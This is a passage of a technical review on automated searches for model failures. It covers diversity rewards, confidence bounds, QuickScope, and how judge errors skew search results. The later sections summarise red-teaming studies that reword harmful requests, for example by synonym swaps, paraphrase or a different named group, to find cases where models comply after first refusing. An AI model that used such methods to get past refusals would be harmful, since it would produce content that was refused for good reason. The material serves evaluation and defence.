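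Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave these verdicts. Crowd workers agreed with it on 75% of a sample, so the exact differences are less certain than you would expect from the decimals.

Jain and colleagues then changed the reward to see what each variety term contributed.

| Reward for variety | Failure rate | Variety in opening words | Distinct skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 0.16 | 108 |
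| Meaning only | 56.5% | 0.19 | 118 |
| Meaning and opening words | 47.6% | 0.53 | 126 |

The generator with no reward for variety produced the questions with the highest failure rate, but it did so by repeating a few templates, such as "How many". Someone comparing the generators by failure rate alone would have picked the one with the narrowest range of questions.

Rewarding differences in meaning didn't stop the generator from repeating its questions, because the measure of difference, *d*₁, only compares questions about the same photograph. The generator could ask nearly the same thing about the next photograph without losing any reward. Counting the opening words across all photographs stopped the repetition, but only when the count covered the first two words. When it covered only one, the generator changed that word and kept the rest of the pattern, and variety stayed at 0.16.

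The questions also became longer and more complicated during training. One asks which traffic light is directly left of a train and south-west of a stop sign higher up in the picture, which a person might need to read twice. Jain and colleagues treat the change as progress toward subtler weaknesses, and some of it probably is. But their validity check covers grammar, clarity and whether the image contains the answer, not whether anyone would ask the question. Some of the extra failures may come from tangled wording rather than poor vision.

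### How each search gets stuck

All these methods can produce nearly the same question again and again, because the easiest way to find another failure is usually to slightly change a question the model already got wrong.

Suppose the target in ProbeLLM fails every variation of "How many years passed between 27 BC and AD 68?" but only 30% of questions on new topics. With β at 0.5, the selection rule would usually put all but a few of 100 questions into the variations. Limiting the number of children per node doesn't prevent this, because each variation can have variations of its own. When Huang and colleagues measure how good a search is, they count failures in each failure mode only up to a set number. The selection score has no such cap, so the fiftieth error about the missing year zero counts as much as the first.

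A larger β would send more questions to new topics, but it would do so even when the local failures are all different. A more direct remedy is to give less credit for a failure that resembles earlier ones, as Jain and colleagues do in their reward. In ProbeLLM, a failure could add 1 minus its similarity to the closest earlier failure, instead of always adding 1. The similarity measure should include the description of the error, because otherwise the search would still give full credit for the same mistake on a question about a tree.

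SEA removes each source error from the collection, so it can't test the same one twice, but its search stays close to where it started. Song and colleagues picked five of GPT-4o's errors at random to show what SEA had found. Four were about artworks or exhibitions, including one about which venue hosted a show called "Six Feet Under" in 2007 and 2008.

When the researchers began from random paragraphs without the 13 categories, most of the topics that emerged across six models were sports, including baseball, swimming and college football rankings. They acknowledge that the starting set affects the result. Since one search covers only 800 of the 28.8 million paragraphs, several short searches from different starting sets would give a better picture of what a model gets wrong than one long search.

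The meeting search protects best against repeated wording because its similarity filter removes close copies. But the filter compares only wording, so it can keep differently worded questions that expose the same weakness. For example, "Who first proposed a rubber case?" and "Who first objected to the budget?" would both pass, even if the assistant fails both because it loses track of speakers.

The same search can also rule out a cognitive demand too soon, because it labels one "dead" after four questions without a failure. If the assistant's true failure rate on that kind of question is 7%, the average for the full search, it will pass all four about three times in four. A planner that avoids dead demands would therefore drop many that are as productive as the rest. Even at a failure rate of 20%, the rule would wrongly label a demand dead 41% of the time.

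A simple quota can limit repetition in any of these methods. AutoDetect allows 15 questions for each knowledge point and then moves on. The drawback is that every point gets 15 questions, even if the first five already make the answer clear.

### When each method suits

SEA is the cheapest way to look for missing facts when a large collection of reliable text exists. It is less suitable for finding reasoning errors. For example, if a model gets a question about a Roman emperor wrong because it doesn't account for the missing year 0, searching for similar paragraphs about Roman emperors doesn't help find other questions that involve the missing year.

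ProbeLLM covers a wider range of subjects, including mathematics and programming, and can produce a useful set of failures from a few hundred questions. It needs questions with definite answers and a starting set of questions, which doesn't have to come from a benchmark.

A planner suits products whose failures are rare and depend on the user's own documents. It can use graded scores as verdicts and take account of near misses, which ProbeLLM's counts ignore. But it uses many tokens: Khairy and colleagues' full search used 2.14 million per failure, even though this was the fewest of their six versions. Most of the tokens were spent evaluating the answers.

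Training a generator makes sense for a team that will ask many thousands of questions, because the generator improves gradually. Training may also become more useful as targets improve. Against Qwen3-VL-8B, a stronger target, Jain and colleagues' small trained generator found failures in 29% of its valid questions. A generator more than twice as large, trained the same way, found them in 39%.

Teams that already know which kinds of question they want to compare can use templates instead. QuickScope chooses among templates using a rule designed to identify, at a stated confidence level, which ones are reliably hard.

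## Testing whether a region is reliably hard

A region can show a high failure rate on a few questions by luck, and a search that covers many regions will find some that do. Suppose the target fails 20% of the questions in every one of 1,000 regions, and is tested on five questions from each. The chance of four or more failures in a region is 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or about 0.67%, so about seven regions will show a failure rate of 80% or 100%. Those regions would come first in a list ranked by failure rate, even though they are no harder than the rest.

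### Why the worst regions look better on a second test

If the target answers new questions from those seven regions, it will fail about one in five of them, as it does everywhere else. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. An observed failure rate depends partly on the region's true rate and partly on luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to new questions.

How far the failure rate falls on a retest depends on how much the regions' true failure rates differ. Suppose ten of the 1,000 regions have a true failure rate of 80%. About seven of those ten will show four or more failures in five questions, as will about seven ordinary regions. The 14 regions on the list will have an average observed failure rate of 85%, which will drop to about 52% on a retest. The other three hard regions won't be on the list.

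Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured this drop on real answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. They used one part of the data to find properties of questions that go with more or fewer errors, and the rest to check them. In a test built so that some questions were harder because they needed several table lookups, six properties passed the first stage. The average difference in error rate between questions with and without each property fell from 46 percentage points to 34. On LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents, one property passed a similar screen, and its difference fell from 36 points to 5.

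The 5 points don't prove that the property is irrelevant, since each part of the LongBench data had only about 60 questions. In simulations with samples this small, Repantis and colleagues' full procedure confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 4% of the time. A small retest can remove regions that looked hard only by chance, but it also removes many that are reliably hard.

A search can also distort a region's observed failure rate before anyone picks the worst regions. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) shows that stopping on a striking result pushes the observed rate up. If a search stops testing a region at its first failure, a region with a true rate of 20% will have an observed rate of 40% on average, because the first failure sometimes comes on the first or second question, which gives a rate of 100% or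 50%. Sending more questions to regions with more failures so far has the opposite effect. If the model happens to answer a region's first few questions correctly, the search sends few more there, so the observed rate stays too low.

### Confidence bounds for many regions

A lower confidence bound is a cautious estimate of how low a region's true failure rate could be. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one. If the search tests *K* regions with *m* questions each, the bound for a region with observed rate *p̂* is

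*L* = *p̂* − √(ln(*K*/δ) / (2*m*))

With δ set to 0.05, the chance that all *K* bounds are correct is at least 95%. The formula includes *K* because about 50 of 1,000 separate 95% bounds could be wrong, and the wrong ones would tend to end up on a list of the worst regions.

| Lower bound on the true failure rate | 5 failures in 5 questions | 190 failures in 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, one region | 0.45 | 0.86 |
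| Hoeffding, 1,000 regions | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| KL bound, 1,000 regions | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Hoeffding, 1,000 regions, stopping at any time | none | 0.72 |

When a search tests 1,000 regions, 190 failures in 200 questions are still enough to show that a region's true failure rate is at least 0.79, but five failures in five questions show almost nothing about that rate.

Hoeffding's inequality is loosest when the true rate is near 0 or 1, as it is in the worst regions. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown, 2025) therefore uses a tighter bound based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. The KL bound is the smallest rate *q* for which *m* × *d*(*p̂*, *q*) is at most ln(*K*/δ), where *d*(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). It raises the bound for 190 failures in 200 from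 0.79 to 0.85, but five questions are still too few.

Testing many groups makes false findings more likely. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) describes a tool called Slice Finder that limits them by giving each new test part of an overall error allowance. Some newer methods don't correct for the number of tests. Zeng and colleagues, for example, run a separate statistical test on each capability in EvalTree and suggest choosing a stricter accuracy threshold to compensate.

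### Why early stopping needs stronger bounds

The first three rows of the table assume that the number of questions is fixed in advance. A search usually checks its results as it goes and stops testing a region when the evidence looks strong enough, so each check is another chance for random variation to pass for strong evidence. If someone calculates an ordinary 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points during data collection, the chance that at least one interval excludes the true value is about 19%, not 5%.

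*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) develops intervals, called confidence sequences, that avoid this problem. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one chosen sample size, while a 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing it at every sample size at once. An analyst can therefore recalculate the interval continuously and stop at any point, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) notes.

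*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple method that allows testing to stop at any time. It divides the error allowance δ among all possible sample sizes and calculates the interval for size *n* using a share of 6δ/(π²*n*²). These shares add up to δ. In a test of 1,000 regions, using this method reduces the lower bound on the failure rate for a region with 190 failures in 200 from 0.79 to 0.72.

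### How QuickScope certifies hard templates

*QuickScope* (Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown, 2026) builds these bounds into the search. It adapts COUP, an algorithm that looks for the best-performing settings for problem-solving software, to look for the question templates on which a language model performs worst.

1. QuickScope treats each template, such as a chain of ten arithmetic steps with the numbers left open, as a region. The search starts with 50 templates drawn at random.
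2. Each time it tests a template, it generates a fresh question from it. A program compares the target's answer with the reference answer, so there is no judge model.
3. It divides its calls between the template with the highest observed failure rate and the strongest challenger, which is the one with the highest *upper* confidence bound among the rest. Suppose the target has failed 45 of 50 questions from template A, 4 of 5 from B and 10 of 50 from C. QuickScope tests A and B, because B's true rate could still be higher than A's and C's almost certainly isn't.
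4. It adds new templates when they seem to offer more than further tests of the current ones. About half of the additions are random. A random forest, which is a set of decision trees trained on the results so far, proposes the others.
5. When a template's lower bound reaches a threshold that the user has set, such as 90%, QuickScope certifies it and stops testing it. This frees calls for templates whose rates are less certain.
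6. If the user wants variety, QuickScope penalizes templates that resemble those it has already certified. Two templates count as similar if many of the trees in the random forest sort them into the same final group.

Testing one question at a time would be slow, so QuickScope sends 20 at once. Ten go to the leading template and ten to challengers. While choosing the challengers' questions, it assumes that each question already chosen will score at its template's lower bound. This lowers the template's upper bound and lets other challengers into the batch.

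The bounds have to hold for every template at every point in the search. When *n* templates are under test and *m* questions have been asked from one of them, QuickScope gives that template an error allowance of 0.01/(26.71*n*²*m*²). With 500 templates, certifying a failure rate of at least 90% takes about 300 failures in a row using a KL bound, and about 1,760 using Hoeffding's. Lundy and colleagues report lower bounds as high as 0.990. Hoeffding's inequality could not produce this even if all 20,000 calls in a run went to one template, so QuickScope must be using a tighter bound.

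To save time, QuickScope updates its old bounds only after the number of templates has grown by half. Until then, the old bounds are too narrow because they were calculated for fewer templates. This makes the test less strict, although Lundy and colleagues call the delay conservative. The effect is tiny, since a fully updated bound in the example above would require about eight more failures.

### What QuickScope found

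Lundy and colleagues tested QuickScope on three benchmarks that generate questions from templates. DyVal contains reasoning problems built from linked steps, Grid Reasoning contains problems about finding the shortest path or the largest island on a grid, and STEER-ME contains multiple-choice questions on microeconomics. Each run used 20,000 model calls, and the comparison method divided the same number evenly among the templates.

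After the search, each method's top templates were retested until each had at least 200 samples in total. For GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, QuickScope's top ten templates had an average failure rate above 0.99 on both DyVal and Grid Reasoning, while the top ten found by even sampling averaged below 0.98. For the top 100 templates on these two benchmarks, every retested rate fell inside the range QuickScope had calculated during the search.

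The retest may have been less independent than this suggests. If the 200 samples include questions from the search, many of the top templates needed few or no new questions, since certification at 90% takes more than 250. The templates from even sampling would have needed nearly 200 new questions each. The conclusion is probably still right, because luck has little effect on a rate measured over several hundred questions.

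The results for GPT-5 mini, which used a slightly older version of QuickScope, show when the search helps most.

| Benchmark | Templates | Calls per template with even sampling | Retested failure rate, QuickScope's top ten | Retested failure rate, top ten from even sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Reasoning | over 2.3 million | under 0.01 | at least 99% | 95% |
| DyVal | 4,440 | 4.5 | 98–100% | 97% |
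| STEER-ME | 303 | 66 | 88–90% | 88–90% |

On STEER-ME, the budget allowed 66 questions per template, and sampling templates evenly did as well as QuickScope. On Grid Reasoning, the budget rarely allowed a second question from the same template, yet the top ten templates found by even sampling still had a failure rate of 95% when retested. This is much less regression to the mean than in the example with 1,000 equal regions. The target apparently fails many grid templates almost every time, so a single failure is good evidence that a template is hard. A benchmark with fewer such templates would be a harder test of both methods.

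STEER-ME's retested rates were also more spread out, and its confidence ranges were wider. A single pass-or-fail result is much noisier at a failure rate of 75% than at 99%, because its variance, *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.19 at the first rate and 0.01 at the second. GPT-5 mini failed 88% to 90% of the questions in the top templates, which is above the ceiling of about 75% that Lundy and colleagues give for this benchmark. That ceiling is the failure rate for guessing among four options, so the model must often have picked particular wrong options instead of guessing at random.

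Timeouts and unreadable answers can't have inflated these rates, because QuickScope counts them as correct. But QuickScope can't detect a mistake that recurs in every question from a template, such as a wrong formula for the reference answers. More samples would only make the false result look more certain. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) traced an apparently dominant failure mode to a similarly persistent error in its judge model's setup.

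A certified rate is also an average over all the questions a template generates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that a few values, such as particular names or numbers, can account for a large share of a template's failures. If a template has a 20% failure rate, the target might always fail the same fifth of the questions, in which case splitting the template would be more useful than certifying it.

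### Choosing what counts as hard

The hardest DyVal templates were all arithmetic chains nine or ten levels deep. A developer could have guessed that long calculations are difficult, so Lundy and colleagues also ran a search that favours failures on simple problems. It divides the failure rate by log₂(*c*^*d*), where *d* is the problem's depth and *c* is the number of branches at each step. With two branches, a 40% failure rate at depth 2 scores 0.20, which is higher than the 0.10 for a 100% failure rate at depth 10.

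Only 6 templates appeared in both searches' top 100. The search for simple failures chose templates of depth 2 or 3 in 89% of cases, while the search by plain failure rate chose depths 7 to 10 in 76%. The simple templates weren't much easier for GPT-5.4 nano, which failed 91.1% of the questions in the top ten, compared with 99.4% in the other search. A developer would probably learn more from the simple failures, though someone should check a few of those questions by hand, since a faulty template could also explain why a model fails a two-step problem so often.

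The penalty for near-duplicates also changes which templates QuickScope certifies. With a threshold of 80%, it certified 81 DyVal templates without the penalty. All of them were arithmetic, so they may reflect a single weakness under different settings. With the penalty, it certified only 46, but six of these were linear equations. On Grid Reasoning, the penalty reduced the number from 87 to 51, and the certified templates covered a wider range of grids.

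### Retesting a region that has no template

Most of the searches described earlier produce regions without templates. For example, the clusters that Huang and colleagues found with ProbeLLM contain only failures, so a retest gives the first real measure of how often the model fails in those regions. Repeating the search can't replace a retest, because their runs start from the same questions to make the results reproducible.

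For the library database that stored each author's name in two places, the region to retest might be "requests to design a database in which several records share the same piece of information".

1. Before anyone writes a new question, fix the description of the region, the version of the target, the scoring instructions, the number of questions and the failure rate that would count as hard. Choose the regions to retest at the same time.
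2. Have someone who hasn't seen the failures or the target's answers write the new questions from the description alone. The model that wrote the search's questions should not write these, because its habits of phrasing may have caused some of the failures. One good arrangement is 100 questions from a different company's model and 100 from people who know the subject. They might ask for databases for a hospital, a football league or a seed catalogue. If the target fails far more of one writer's questions than the other's, the wording probably matters as much as the subject.
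3. For comparison, have the same writers produce similar questions from just outside the region, such as requests for databases in which no information is shared.
4. Have a separate checker, who also hasn't seen the target's answers, remove near-duplicates and questions that don't fit the description, and confirm the reference answers. Removing questions after the target has answered them would bring selection back in.
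5. Put each question to the target once. The same question can produce a pass one time and a failure the next, as *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out, but with 200 calls to spend, 200 different questions describe the region better than ten answers to each of 20.
6. Score the answers, have people check a sample of both passes and failures, and calculate a lower bound that allows for the number of regions retested.

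Step 2 is unnecessary if a large set of unused questions already exists. Zeng and colleagues had a model pick out the questions in a separate test set that matched each described weakness. This takes fewer resources, and the questions are as natural as the set they come from, but only a handful may fall in a narrow region.

The number of questions is fixed in advance, so the retest can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution, instead of a bound that allows for early stopping. *BEAVER* (2025) used this interval with 300 prompts per task and found that raising the confidence from 95% to 99% lowered the bounds by only one or two points. Each region needs 99% confidence for five regions to have a joint confidence of 95%.

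Retesting a short list also gives tighter bounds than testing everything. With ten regions and 95% joint confidence, a region with 190 failures in 200 new questions has a Clopper–Pearson lower bound of about 0.90 on its failure rate, and a region with 120 failures has one of about 0.51. At ProbeLLM's cost of 5 to 10 cents per question, testing 200 questions in each of ten regions would cost $100 to $200, not counting people's time or the questions from outside each region.

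*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) follows several of these rules. It screened families of questions on development items and dropped one family because the screening model solved it. One part of the study started with nine pairs of questions and later added 21. The paper specified its main tests in advance, ran them only on the 21 new pairs, and corrected for the number of tests. It reported combined estimates for all 30 pairs separately from those tests.

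If a region fails the retest, a developer can use the results to narrow its description, but the next retest needs new questions. Repantis and colleagues similarly warn that splitting old answers in a different way shows how sensitive a result is to the split but doesn't independently confirm the result.

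## How the search concentrates the judge's mistakes

A retest on new questions shows whether a region's high failure rate was luck. But a judge that also scores the retest will probably repeat its mistakes, so the retest won't show whether the failures were real. These mistakes are also likely to be more common in the regions a search reports than in the target's answers overall.

### Why the search moves toward the judge's mistakes

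1. A search sends more questions to regions with a high observed failure rate. In ProbeLLM, for example, the selection score that Huang and colleagues use is this rate plus a bonus for rarely visited questions.
2. False alarms raise the observed failure rate. The search has only the verdicts to go on, so a false alarm counts as much as a real failure.
3. False alarms are more common in some regions than in others.
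4. Between two regions that are equally hard for the target, the search will therefore favour the one where the judge raises more false alarms. If the difference in false alarms is large enough, it will favour that region even over one with more real failures.

The first two steps follow from how these searches work, but the third needs evidence. Some comes from Fiedler, who tested his two judges on law and engineering questions as well as mathematics and biology. The table shows the results with Gemma 3 12B as the target.

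| Subject | True failure rate | False-alarm rate, Gemma 4 31B | Observed failure rate, Gemma 4 31B | False-alarm rate, Mistral Large | Observed failure rate, Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26% | 12% | 29% | 11% | 22% |
| Biology | 23% | 25% | 33% | 25% | 30% |
| Law | 67% | 23% | 52% | 14% | 28% |
| Engineering | 61% | 53% | 76% | 30% | 52% |

With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, a search would rank engineering first, although the target failed more of the law questions. With Mistral Large, it would rank biology above law, even though the true failure rate was almost three times as high in law.

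These false-alarm rates may be somewhat too high. The judges saw the target's reasoning but not its final answer or the reference answer, and had to decide whether the reasoning led to the correct option. If the target reached the right option through bad reasoning, a judge that objected would be correct, but its verdict appears in the table as a false alarm.

At least one search has drifted in this way. In 2024, Samvelyan and colleagues built Rainbow Teaming, which looks for prompts that draw unsafe answers from a model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Rainbow Teaming's judge began to mistake safe answers for unsafe ones, and that the search then favoured the prompts that caused the mistake. The team switched to a judge that compares answers instead of scoring them, which was harder to fool. Such errors can easily go unnoticed because a search that records a false alarm as a success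 never re-examines it, as *REPRO* (2026) points out.

### A worked example

Suppose the judge detects 90% of real failures in each of two regions. Region A has a fair number of real failures and few false alarms. Region B has hardly any real failures, but the judge often marks good answers there as failures.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10% | 2% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 30% |
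| Real failures the judge marks, as a share of all answers | 10% × 90% = 9.0% | 2% × 90% = 1.8% |
| False alarms, as a share of all answers | 90% × 5% = 4.5% | 98% × 30% = 29.4% |
| Observed failure rate | 13.5% | 31.2% |
| Share of marked answers that are real failures | 67% | 6% |

The search ranks region B well above region A, though the target fails five times as often in A. Any false-alarm rate above about 12% in B would put it ahead, so 30% is more than enough.

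Following the judge's verdicts also makes the list of failures worse. If the search divides 1,000 questions evenly between the two regions, the judge marks about 224 failures, of which 54 are real. If the search sends 900 of the questions to region B, the judge marks about 294, of which only 25 are real. The second search would look better by the number of failures marked, even though it found fewer than half as many real ones.

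The correction formula for judge errors doesn't help if the false-alarm rate was measured in a different region. With the 5% measured in region A, the corrected rate for region B is (0.312 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 31%, almost the same as the uncorrected 31.2%. With region B's own false-alarm rate of 30%, the result is (0.312 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 2%, which is the true rate.

An average over many regions isn't much better. Suppose 95 regions are like A and five are like B. An audit of answers drawn evenly from all 100 would find a false-alarm rate of about 6%, which sounds acceptable. But the five regions at the top of the search's list would all be like B, and correcting their failure rates with that average false-alarm rate would still give about 30%.

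Testing more questions doesn't help either. A retest of region B on 1,000 new questions would still show a failure rate of about 31%, give or take three percentage points.

False alarms are most likely to dominate a search when real failures are rare. If the target instead failed half the questions in region A, the observed failure rate there would be 47.5%, and the search would favor region A over region B.

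### What happened when people checked 312 flagged cases

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 behave as their developers' safety documents claim. A failure here means complying with a harmful request that the model should refuse. People checked every failure that the judges reported.

The researchers started with 97 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. A program reworded them, for example by swapping in synonyms, removing an adjective, paraphrasing the whole request or naming a different group of people. Automatic filters rejected versions that were ungrammatical or unnatural, and most kinds of rewording also had to stay close to the original in meaning. Both models then answered the 1,836 reworded prompts that remained.

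Three judge models labelled each answer as a refusal or as compliance, and the majority decided. If a model had refused the original request but complied with a reworded version, the program flagged the case as a possible failure. It flagged 312 cases.

Three researchers then reviewed each case independently. They first decided whether the reworded prompt still had the harmful intent of the original. If it did, or if they weren't sure, they decided whether the answer really complied. They discussed disagreements and took the majority view.

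| Result of the review | Cases |
|---|---|
| The prompt had lost its harmful intent | 159 |
| The reviewers could not agree on the prompt's intent | 18 |
| The answer did not really comply | 94 |
| Compliance was unclear, or the reviewers could not agree | 22 |
| Confirmed failure | 19 |

The reviewers confirmed only 19 of the 312 cases (6.1%) as failures. Their agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.557), but even counting every unresolved case as a failure would raise the total to just 59 (19%).

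In the largest group, the judges may have been right that the model complied, and the problem was that the prompt no longer asked for anything harmful. The judges were more clearly wrong about the 94 answers that didn't really comply, which make up 70% of the 135 answers the reviewers assessed.

The study also shows how flagging concentrates bad questions. In a sample of 150 reworded prompts, 89% had kept their harmful intent, but only 28% of the flagged cases had clearly kept it. A harmless prompt is much more likely to be answered, and therefore to be flagged. If the sample is representative, prompts that hadn't clearly kept their intent were about 20 times as likely to be flagged as the rest.

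Repeating the test wouldn't have removed these cases. When the researchers gave the same model each flagged prompt four more times, about 80% of the new answers again counted as compliance.

Adding up the study's counts by subject gives a real example of regions A and B. The table counts each prompt once per model and leaves out any prompt whose original version that model had answered.

| Subject | Prompts tested | Flagged | Confirmed |
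|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 1,225 | 209 (17.1%) | 5 (0.4%) |
| Mental health and self-harm | 948 | 60 (6.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Violence and other harms | 1,244 | 43 (3.5%) | 13 (1.0%) |

A search that followed the judges' flags would have concentrated on fairness and bias, where the judges flagged prompts almost five times as often as in the violence category. But the violence category had more confirmed failures (13, compared with 5 in fairness and bias). That difference could be due to chance, so the data don't prove that the model is weaker on violence, though they also give no reason to think it is weaker on fairness and bias.

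The program wrote its prompts without using the models' answers, so these results come from filtering alone. A search would have written more prompts like the flagged ones and would probably have produced an even larger share of false failures.

### How judges do on answers that another judge has flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well judges perform when the type of prompt and the target model change. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four openly available models, using five prompting methods. One judge flagged answers as harmful, and people rated 6,642 of the flagged answers on a five-point scale, where 3 or more counted as harmful.

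People considered only 1,437 of the answers (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts and description of the ratings support this reading.) The first judge had wrongly labeled the other 78% as harmful.

The researchers then gave four other judges 2,746 of these answers, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better than that. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the answers. When the researchers used the requests without special prompting, one judge was right about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

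Making the judges stricter or more lenient wouldn't have solved the problem. The study tested this using AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful answer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the judge JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the prompting method.

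The 0.64 came from a method that searches for prompts without using a judge, and the 0.48 came from a version of the same method that uses a judge's verdicts to guide the search. The selection argument predicts this difference, but it comes from a single comparison with no margin of error.

The four judges also tended to make the same mistakes. One was right about 59% of the answers overall, but only 30% of those that the other three had all misjudged. For another, the figures were 54% and 17%. For several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

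The study's coin-flip result may not hold for judges in ordinary use, because every answer in the test had already triggered one judge. This removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognize. Some disagreement may also come from different definitions, since people rated whether the target was willing to comply, not whether its instructions would work. The judges were also small, specialized models, one of them based on Llama 2 from 2023, so a current general-purpose model may do much better. Still, the test resembles checking a search's list of failures, which also consists entirely of answers that a judge has flagged.

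### Evidence that judges can be reliable

Both studies asked judges whether an answer was harmful, a question that has no reference answer. ProbeLLM's judge has a reference answer for every question, and it agreed with people on every audited case. If a reference answer reduced the false-alarm rate in region B from 30% to 2%, the observed failure rate there would be 3.8%, lower than region A's.

Reference answers can still be wrong, and those errors can cluster too. If the generator often gets one subject wrong, the judge will mark correct answers in that subject as wrong, even if it compares them with the reference answers perfectly, and the search will then favor that subject.

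*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a judge can stay reliable during a search without reference answers. ARES builds requests for unsafe content from four ingredients, including a topic and a persona. For the first 500 rounds, it chooses them evenly. After that, when the judge rates an answer as harmful, ARES becomes more likely to use the same ingredients and others in their categories.

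Three security researchers labeled 100 random answers from this process. All three agreed with the judge on every answer it had marked as safe, and on average they agreed with 96% of its unsafe verdicts. Labels from DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from a different company, matched the judge's on 98% of the safe answers and 97% of the unsafe ones.

This audit included answers the search had selected. ARES stopped after about 4,000 failures, and its reported success rate of 63.5% implies about 6,300 attempts, so the 500 even rounds were probably a small part of the total. The audit is therefore a fairer test than checking a judge on a standard benchmark.

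But the ARES researchers didn't sample each region separately. ARES has six categories for topic alone, so 100 answers would average about 17 per category. If one region supplied 4% of the answers marked unsafe and all of them were false alarms, agreement on unsafe answers could still be 96%. ARES does limit how often it can choose any one ingredient, which should keep a bad region from dominating the search. Huang and colleagues also report a single agreement figure for ProbeLLM, which doesn't show how agreement varies between clusters.

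The annotators in the ARES audit also used the judge's scoring rules, so they tested whether the judge applied the rules correctly, not whether the rules were sensible. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the search can be no better than its judge and that their audit covers only the models and subjects they tested.

A good audit of one search may not apply to the next. After the researchers retrained the target on the failures, a second search succeeded in only 4.3% of attempts. If the judge wrongly marked 4% of correct answers as failures, this would have made little difference to the first search, but it could explain nearly all the failures reported in the second.

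### Failures that the search never explores

A lenient judge causes the opposite problem. Suppose the target fails 40% of the questions in region C, but the judge detects only 10% of those failures and wrongly flags 2% of the correct answers. The observed failure rate is 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.02, or 5.2%. The search would leave region C for region A, where the target fails only a quarter as often.

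Fiedler's law questions are a less extreme example. Mistral Large detected only 28% of Gemma 3's wrong answers in law, so it ranked law below biology. A search that used Mistral Large as the judge could have moved on from law after a few questions.

Missed failures are harder to find than false alarms because they look like any other pass, and the search tries few further questions in a region where the target seems to do well.

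Reviewing only the flagged answers can't reveal this problem. In both safety studies above, people labelled only answers that a judge had flagged, and Moshood and colleagues warn that they may therefore have missed real failures. Their judges left about 3,100 answers unflagged. If just 1% of those were real failures, that would be about 31, more than the 19 the review confirmed. To detect a share that small, people would have to review several hundred unflagged answers.

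### Checking a region before reporting it

A developer can check the reported regions in three stages, starting with the one that takes the least effort. Each stage should use answers to new questions, as in any retest.

It helps to use a second judge, which should come from a different model family and take no part in the search. In region B, a second judge with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would mark 6.7% of answers as failures, compared with the first judge's 31.2%. A gap that large is a good reason to have people look at the region before anyone tries to fix it.

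If both judges vote during the search, the search can drift toward questions that both judges get wrong, and the second judge is no longer an independent check. Even if the second judge is kept out of the search, it won't catch mistakes that both judges make. The results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that these shared mistakes are common among flagged answers.

People should review both flagged and unflagged answers. They should see the question, the answer and, if there is one, a separately checked reference answer. They shouldn't know the judge's verdict or which region the search identified as weak. Shuffling flagged and unflagged answers together, along with some from other regions, helps hide both.

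Suppose the target answers 200 new questions from region B and the judge flags 62 of the answers. People review 30 flagged answers and 30 unflagged ones. They would probably find about two real failures in the first group and none in the second. The estimated failure rate is

*T* = *O* × *f* + (1 − *O*) × *u*

where *O* is the observed failure rate, *f* is the share of reviewed flagged answers that are real failures, and *u* is the same share for unflagged answers. Here it is 0.31 × 2/30 + 0.69 × 0/30, or about 2%. Sixty reviews are enough to show that most of region B's failures are false, but they don't give a precise rate. Finding no failures in 30 unflagged answers is compatible with a true share of nearly 10%, which would add six or seven points to the estimate.

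People make mistakes too, especially when the scoring rules are vague or the subject is outside their expertise. At least two people should review each answer, and the report should include the number of cases they couldn't settle.

Reviewing only the reported regions would also miss region C, because the search never reports it. Some reviews should therefore cover unflagged answers from regions the search abandoned. In region C, 38% of the unflagged answers are real failures, so a sample of ten would almost certainly include one. Reviewing ten answers from each of 1,000 regions would take too long, but a developer could combine small regions into broader subjects and sample from those. This would catch a judge that is lenient across a whole subject but could still miss one that is lenient in a single small region.

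People can calibrate the judge within a region by labelling a random sample of answers from it. With 200 answers from region B, they would estimate the judge's false-alarm rate there at about 30%, give or take six points, which is precise enough to show that the 5% rate from region A doesn't apply.

The detection rate would be much less certain, because the 200 answers would contain only about four real failures. Even if the developer knew the detection rate, the corrected failure rate would be 2%, give or take about ten points, while the human labels alone would give 2%, give or take two points. In a region like this, the developer should report the human estimate and use the calibration only to diagnose the judge.

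Calibration is more useful in a region with many failures and many good answers, particularly if the same judge will score thousands more answers there. However, it carries over any mistakes in the human labels. It can also go out of date when the target is retrained, because the judge may make different mistakes on the new model's answers, so a developer should have people label a new sample after retraining.

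## What a discovered failure rate says about the model

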